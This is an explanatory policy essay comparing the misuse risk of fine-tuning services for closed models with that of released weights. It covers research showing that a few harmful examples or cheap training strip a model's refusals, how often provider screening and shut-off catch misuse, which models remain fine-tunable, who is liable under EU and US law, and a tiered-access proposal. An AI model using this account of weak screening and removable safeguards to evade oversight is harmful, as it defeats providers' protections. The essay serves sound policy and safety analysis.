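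GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an open-weight biology model whose developers left hazardous data out of its training. Other researchers partly restored the missing abilities by training the model further. GovAI says such filtering slows attackers but does not stop them, and warns that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill needed to get around it. A customer of a closed service could try to upload the same kind of data, but the provider would have a chance to check it before training the model.

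Both gpt-oss and o3 are old models now, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same pace. Their method is therefore more useful today than their result, but few developers have adopted it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such an attack before release.

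Losing refusals also becomes more dangerous as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its refusals and the same model without them widens with model size. This applies to both released weights and fine-tuning services, including when a provider offers its most capable models for fine-tuning.

### Are the two risks equivalent?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models "closer to that of open-access models". They were objecting to proposed rules that assumed nobody outside the company could modify a leading closed model. In the same sentence, they acknowledged that closed models have more options for protection, so they described the gap in risk as narrowing, not gone.

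Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, goes further, calling the removal of guardrails "just as easy and affordable" for closed models. It advises policymakers to concentrate on how people use models instead of on whether the weights are public. The best argument for this advice is that if rules covered only open-weight models, people could still cheaply remove guardrails through fine-tuning services, which is a good reason to regulate those services.

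It is a weaker reason to treat the two alike, because it covers only the first row of the table of powers. Stanford HAI also notes that no known protection can guarantee that customers won't make a closed model harmful. But a protection that stops half the attempts is worth having, and released weights don't allow even partial protection.

Murphy and colleagues want both policymakers and companies to judge any fine-tunable model by its "evil twin", the version without refusals. Tse and colleagues apply a similar standard to released weights, judging them by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make. But they let developers of closed models assess the system as it is meant to run, with its refusals and monitoring in place.

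That leniency makes sense only if customers have to use the system the developer intended. Once a company sells fine-tuning, customers can run versions that don't refuse, so an assessment that assumes refusals no longer describes what the company sells. Tse and colleagues partly concede this when they call the contrast "less clean in practice" because of fine-tuning APIs.

However, a harmful fine-tuned version of a hosted model stays on the provider's computers, behind whatever filters the provider runs, so the rule is less suited to comparing a service with a release. A fairer test would be to train the worst version a customer could make through the service, leave the filters and monitoring on, and measure what harmful output still gets through.

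Providers can run most of that test. OpenAI's model card mentions that the company ran some of its benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed model that customers could fine-tune in 2025.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes the most direct case that the risks differ, arguing that removing safeguards is cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. The paper adds that a provider can detect the same attack through an API and revoke the attacker's access, while nobody can do either with a downloaded copy.

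The claim about price is weak for a single attack but looks much stronger once people share the result. If one person spends $200 removing a model's safeguards and 10,000 others download the modified model, the removal costs two cents per download. The downloaders also need no skill or training data, and they don't risk a provider rejecting their file.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but how much that matters depends on the model. A copy of gpt-oss will be able to do in 2030 whatever it could do in 2025, though by then most misusers will probably have something better, and defences may have improved. Irreversibility matters most when a model is the first of its kind to be dangerous, because nobody has had time to prepare and the developer can't withdraw the weights until they have.

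"Detectable" is the weakest part of the argument. It describes what a provider could do, and screening misses many harmful jobs.

### The value of an off switch

A provider can switch off a model only after it notices something wrong. Suppose it has the same chance d of noticing the misuse on each day, and that the misuser needs the model for n days. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

$$P = (1 - d)^{n}$$

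The table gives this chance for three invented detection rates. The calculation treats each day's risk of detection as independent of earlier days, although in practice suspicion probably builds up.

| Daily chance of discovery | Needs the model for 1 day | 30 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97% | 84% |
| 1% | 99% | 74% | 16% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% | Under 0.1% |

The provider's ability to cut off access is useful against a fraud that runs for months, even if the chance of discovery is only 1% a day. The fraudster will probably lose the model before the fraud is finished, and will then need a new account, a new training job and another pass through the screening. If the fraudster had downloaded the model instead, the developer could not take it away after discovering the fraud.

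But cutting off access does almost nothing, at any of these rates, to stop someone who needs only one set of instructions, because they can get the answer on the first afternoon and save it. Only a filter that blocks the answer or screening that stops the fine-tuning job would help. If a provider has neither, and its model can supply information that could cause a catastrophe, this customer is almost as dangerous with the service as with released weights. Release would still be worse overall, because it would give the same opportunity to people who couldn't open an account or get a file past the screening.

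A provider can also stop misusers it has not noticed. If it learns that its models are more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the filters for every customer, stop accepting new jobs, or withdraw a model along with all the versions customers have made from it. This would also hurt honest customers who had built products on those versions. The simple formula omits this ability, so it understates the benefit of not releasing the weights.

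## Which models can be customised, by whom, and who answers for the result?

A provider can withdraw a closed model together with every version its customers have fine-tuned from it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. By then it will also have stopped training new fine-tuned versions for self-serve customers.

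### OpenAI opens its service, then closes it

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, two months before Qi and colleagues published their attack on the model. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. Fine-tuning for GPT-4o followed in August 2024, at $25 per million training tokens. For the first month, OpenAI gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day, many times what fine-tuning on ten examples needs.

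The company began to close the service less than three years after opening it.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, with their fine-tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for all remaining self-serve customers |
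| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, with all fine-tuned versions |

Most of these dates come from the retirement schedule that OpenAI publishes for developers. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models retiring that day, and a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Deprecation notice*, lists the other two. A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model, so a customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have little more than a week to use it.

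OpenAI gave a commercial reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. The company said that writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than training, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passage does not mention misuse. Harmful fine-tuning may have contributed to the decision, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did.

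The explanation is plausible in itself. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is too slow, expensive and risky compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who is also quoted, thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else has moved on to improving the software around the model.

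The closure covers self-serve fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads a file and starts the job without talking to anyone. In 2024, OpenAI also offered to have its own researchers build custom models with selected customers. OpenAI can get to know a company with that kind of contract much more easily than someone who signs up with a credit card.

Outside researchers also lose the ability to test OpenAI's newest models by fine-tuning them. Qi and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues, and the team that discovered emergent misalignment all trained OpenAI's models through its commercial API. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the subject of the 2023 experiment, is no longer available there. Researchers will have to rely on OpenAI to find out whether its newest models would still refuse harmful requests after being trained on ten harmful examples.

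### What customers can still train

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, now offers more of them for fine-tuning than OpenAI does. In May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, and most of these for preference fine-tuning as well. It also listed o4-mini and GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning.

Microsoft is also keeping the models for longer. Organisations that became customers by the end of March 2026 could go on training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September, and can run the results until March 31, 2027, according to Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run for a year after Microsoft stops training them, so OpenAI's shutdown in January will not remove them all from use. When two companies host the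 same closed model, whichever company is running a dangerous version must switch it off, and both must act to withdraw the whole model.

Microsoft decides case by case who may train GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model on its list. At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 from preview to "gated GA", meaning that the service is finished and supported but open only to approved customers. Microsoft describes access as invitation-only and tells interested customers to contact their account team. The announcement recommends the new arrangement for its compliance guarantees and service commitments, and gives no safety reason for restricting access.

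When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as having reached its "High" threshold in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. gpt-oss-120b stayed below the same threshold even after OpenAI's own adversarial fine-tuning. Of the fine-tuning methods, outsiders know least about reinforcement fine-tuning.

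A customer's grader may also be hard for Microsoft to inspect. Microsoft (2026) recommends simple graders where they are sufficient, and it includes "endpoint-based" graders among them. With these, the service sends each answer to an address the customer chooses and gets a score back. The customer can therefore keep the scoring rule on their own computer, so that Microsoft sees only the scores. In April 2026, customers could train o4-mini this way from 13 of Microsoft's cloud regions.

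In November, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of "Programmed Training", in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft supplies the processors. For models with released weights, this is mainly a convenience. With a closed model, it would give customers control over a part of the process that providers have so far kept to themselves. SafeGrad, Antibody and similar defences work by changing the training loop, so a provider that lets customers write their own loop must either forbid them to remove such defences or do without them.

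Google still lets ordinary cloud customers tune Gemini models, and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its worked example. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The model Anthropic announced for this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Customers can also adapt Amazon's own Nova models on Bedrock or, more deeply, through Nova Forge.

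Mistral, a French developer, opened a fine-tuning service in 2024. Microsoft also lists Mistral's Ministral-3B for supervised fine-tuning. The model has about three billion weights and is small enough to run on a good laptop. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so its customers often don't need a hosted service.

The risk depends on which model a company offers for fine-tuning, and the companies do not offer their strongest models. The table compares the newest closed models known to be available for fine-tuning with each developer's strongest model in late 2026.

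| Developer | Newest closed model customers can train | Who can train it | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through its own API | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Invited customers | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers | Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Bedrock customers, as of May 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

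GPT-4.1 is 20 months old and Claude 3 Haiku is almost three years old, which is very old at the current pace of development. OpenAI will retire the ordinary GPT-5 from its own API on December 11, 2026, and recommends a model from the GPT-6 generation instead. A customer who removed the refusals from any of these models would have a model much less capable than the same developer's best model without refusals. Google comes closest to offering a current model for tuning to anyone with a billing account, and it has published less about safety checks on tuned models than OpenAI or Microsoft has.

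This gap between the models companies sell and the models they let customers fine-tune is a real protection, perhaps a better one than screening. But as far as outsiders can tell, it is an unintended result of business decisions. If demand for fine-tuning returned, a company could quickly offer its best model for it.

### Hosted, but not closed

Customers who want to train something newer can use models with released weights, and they no longer need their own computers. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes one service for this, Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded. When Tinker launched in October 2025, it was a free private beta, and developers had to request access. Early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the safety organisation Redwood Research trained models for work such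 as proving theorems and reasoning about chemistry.

Tinker gives customers much finer control than the services described so far. OpenAI's customers upload a file and wait, whereas a Tinker customer runs a program on their own machine that repeatedly calls the service. One command, "forward_backward", sends a batch of examples, calculates the loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) and works out how each trainable weight should change. Another, "sample", generates answers from the partly trained model. The customer decides how to calculate the loss, what data to use next and when to stop, while Tinker manages the processors. The customer can switch from a small model to Qwen-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion weights, by changing one line of code.

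Tinker trains with LoRA, so a matrix W in the original model becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are the trained matrices. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. If B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, they hold 256,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. The customer can download B and A from Tinker, download W from wherever the model's developer published it, and add them up. The altered model then runs on any suitable computer, with no connection to Thinking Machines.

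A closed provider could in principle give its customers B and A too, but these matrices would be useless without W, which the provider keeps. A service is therefore closed because the original weights are secret, and the website and rented processors have little to do with it. Tinker is hosted in that training happens on the company's computers, but the company cannot switch off a downloaded model, read its answers or put a filter in front of it. If Tinker refuses a job, the customer can train the same model somewhere else.

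Several other services work this way. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises turning open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own", and the customer again writes the training loop. Microsoft's list includes both closed and open models, with GPT-4.1 next to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A rule for all "fine-tuning APIs" would cover every one of these services, although a provider's control over the resulting model ranges from nearly complete to almost none.

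When a model's weights are already public, such a service adds very little risk if the model is small, but it may add a fair amount for the largest models. Tse and colleagues thought that the need for computing power and skill kept that risk mostly to well-resourced groups. Tinker's purpose is to provide the computing power for fine-tuning and reduce the skill required. The user still has to find a computer to run the finished model, or pay another company to host it.

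Companies that train or host altered open models could do some checking, because they see the training data or the traffic and can turn away an obvious criminal. But a customer refused by one company can try another, so a refusal mostly just causes delay unless most of the other companies refuse too.

The services also affect which route a misuser would choose. In May, Microsoft added DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6, two open-weight models from 2026, to its catalogue. Models like these are probably more capable than GPT-4.1, the best model that most of OpenAI's remaining customers can fine-tune. Someone who wants a strong model without refusals therefore has less and less reason to try to get past a closed provider's filters.

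### Who answers for the customised model

If the school in Qi and colleagues' example trained its tutor through a closed service, and the tutor then gave a teenager dangerous advice, at least two organisations would have been involved. If Microsoft provided the service, there would be three: OpenAI trained the original model, Microsoft ran the fine-tuning and tested the result, and the school chose the data and gave the tutor to children.

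The contract tends to make the customer responsible for the result. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it promised that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control", while also monitoring customers' applications for breaches of its usage policies. That description fits poorly with how the service works, because the customer cannot copy the model, inspect its weights or keep it running after January 14. OpenAI holds all of those powers, so it has a weak case for denying any responsibility. In any case, a contract between OpenAI and the school can settle which of them reimburses the other, but it does not bind the teenager.

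#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider's duties include writing technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. A customer who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to the modification.

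In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a customer who modifies a model becomes a provider. This happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer cannot find out that figure, which is likely with a closed model, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

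A rough calculation shows how far away that is. The computing power for training is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. When a customer fine-tunes the same model, N is the same in both cases and cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{customer}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{customer}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

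So to reach the threshold, the customer has to train on about a third as many tokens as the developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion, which would cost $125 million at the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4o. Microsoft accepts training files of up to 512 megabytes, or very roughly 130 million tokens, so the customer would have to train on a full file almost 40,000 times. A ten-example attack with five passes might use 10,000 tokens, which is one 500-millionth of the threshold.

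Reinforcement fine-tuning uses more computing power per example because the model has to write and grade many answers. Microsoft pauses these jobs when their cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can then continue without a further limit.

The one-third threshold makes sense given that the Commission did not want every business with a customised chatbot to write a model developer's documentation. The Commission also acknowledged that few modifications at the time would reach it. But computing power is a poor measure of lost safety. Experiments since 2023 show that a fine-tuning job costing cents can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. Because the guidelines call the one-third figure only indicative, one could argue that such a job significantly changes systemic risk, whatever it costs. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final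 interpretation of the Act.

Until a court takes that view, the school is not the provider of a general-purpose model, and responsibility for the model stays with its original developer. The school may have separate duties for the tutor as a finished AI system. This is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer or its host can test the fine-tuned version and shut it down. The same rule leaves a gap for released weights, because someone who spends $200 to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model stays far below the threshold, and the original developer cannot control the modified model.

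Compensation falls under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Anyone who substantially modifies a product is liable as its manufacturer, but only if the modification happened outside the original manufacturer's control. A modification that the manufacturer carries out or consents to counts as within its control, so a developer that sells fine-tuning and runs the job itself would find it hard to argue that it had no control over the change. Courts have yet to apply this to a fine-tuned model, but who pays compensation could depend on whether the model was customised through a closed service or downloaded and modified independently.

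#### The United States

American law has not settled who is liable for harm caused by a customised model. Courts have to apply general rules on negligence and defective products, and judges disagree on whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used a chatbot made by Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, including one against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on how to divide responsibility between a chatbot's maker and the company behind the underlying model.

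The component argument could matter a lot for fine-tuning. Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a sound component is not liable for a bad product someone else builds with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product. A company that publishes weights and never hears of the customer could say that it took no part. A company that received the school's file, ran the training and tested the result would find that harder to argue. But the school chose the data, and a court might well decide that this choice made the tutor dangerous.

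California's Senate Bill 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for most fine-tuned copies of the largest models. Anyone whose fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million would instead have become the developer of a new model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies equally to the school and the developer, but it doesn't say how to divide the blame between them.

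#### The companies' own frameworks

The leading developers also have safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protections when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that these frameworks, like the laws, focus on what a developer must do and barely address who may obtain the ability.

AI developers' safety frameworks mention fine-tuning mostly as a way of testing models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tells evaluators to match their efforts to the access outsiders will have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights the company plans to release. A paid fine-tuning service would be an equally good example. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) called for testing models without their safety training, on the assumption that someone might jailbreak them or steal their weights.

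By testing a model without refusals, a company can learn most of what it needs to know before offering that model for fine-tuning. But neither provision sets a level of ability above which the company must bar customers from training the model or check who they are first.

### Proposals for a middle tier

*MAIAM*, published in September 2026, is an attempt at such a rule. It builds on earlier work on structured access, in which a developer offers a model through a controlled interface so that the developer can monitor users and cut off their access. Unlike that work, the paper proposes sorting users as well as models, and having a public body do the sorting rather than the developer.

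It proposes three tiers. The first, for learning, offers deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously and whose weights may be public. The second is for research and business, and its users must register, prove their identity and accept conditions that get stricter as models get more capable. The third holds the most powerful models. Only vetted organisations may use them, for approved purposes, with full records and no downloads.

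A system gets a tier on each of four scales, and the highest one counts:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\; T_{\text{autonomy}},\; T_{\text{domain}},\; T_{\text{use}})$$

A small, simple model that a trading firm fine-tunes to summarise bond prices for its dealers would be in the first tier based on capability and autonomy alone. But the proposal puts in the third tier any system offered for operational use in financial markets, so the firm would need the same vetting as someone using a frontier model. Calling a powerful model educational, however, does not lower its tier.

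The fourth scale also takes account of safety. If someone has shown that a model's safeguards can be removed, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer provides better evidence. This fits the findings on fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues successfully tampered with all 21 of the open-weight models they tested, and Murphy and colleagues had similar results with closed ones. But if every model fails, regulators cannot use the criterion to decide which ones to worry about. It would work better if they applied it to the whole service, including its filters and monitoring.

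Parts of a middle tier already exist. Microsoft's invitations for GPT-5 are one example, and Anthropic's requirement that early customers apply to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku was another. OpenAI will retire a cybersecurity model in February 2027 and recommends that its users switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that access varies by customer. But these companies choose their own criteria, and an account manager may approve a customer based on how much it is likely to spend.

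#### Cost

Most of the cost of checking a customer is fixed, however much the customer spends. If a proper check took $500 of staff time, the charge would be negligible for a bank, but it would raise the price of a graduate student's $50 training job elevenfold. The provider could absorb the cost, but then it would prefer large customers and might stop serving small ones. Checks reduce risk more when the model is more dangerous, which is an argument for vetting people who want to train GPT-5 but not a trading firm that wants a less dangerous model to summarise bonds.

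#### Privacy

The third tier would record each user's identity and what they do. A provider, and perhaps a regulator, could then keep records of a hospital pharmacy's project built on patients' questions. The pharmacy might reasonably decide to download an open-weight model and train it in its own building. MAIAM counts local and private use among the main benefits of open weights. Overly demanding vetting could therefore push careful customers towards models that nobody screens, and they would lose the provider's safety test.

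Some of this intrusion on customers is avoidable. A provider needs to know that a customer is a registered pharmacy with a named person in charge, but it can check that without reading the training file. A customer who accepts identity checks might fairly expect less inspection of its data.

#### Concentration of power

The objection about power is harder to answer. Whoever runs the tiers decides which businesses may build on the best models, which researchers may examine them and which countries' organisations count as trustworthy. MAIAM compares three options for who should decide. Developers act quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Legislators have authority but act slowly and make crude distinctions. The paper favours independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards organisation publishing common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering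 Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

That would be better than an account manager, but it would take years to set up. The analogy is also imperfect, because the task force publishes standards that anyone may adopt and does not license anyone to use the internet. A body that controlled access to frontier models could withhold something much more valuable, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to pressure it.

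In 2024, the American government's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Models have become far more capable since then, so the conclusion may no longer hold, but the method was sound. Restrictions that deny people access should rest on evidence that models at a particular level of ability are dangerous.

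A badly designed tier would do the most damage to research. The public knows that fine-tuning removes refusals largely because people without special permission bought the service and tried it. MAIAM would give auditors and red-teamers their own class of access in the second and third tiers, which is sensible provided that the company being examined does not choose them. If the provider controlled invitations, a team planning to show that ten examples could break GPT-5's safeguards would first have to ask the provider for access.
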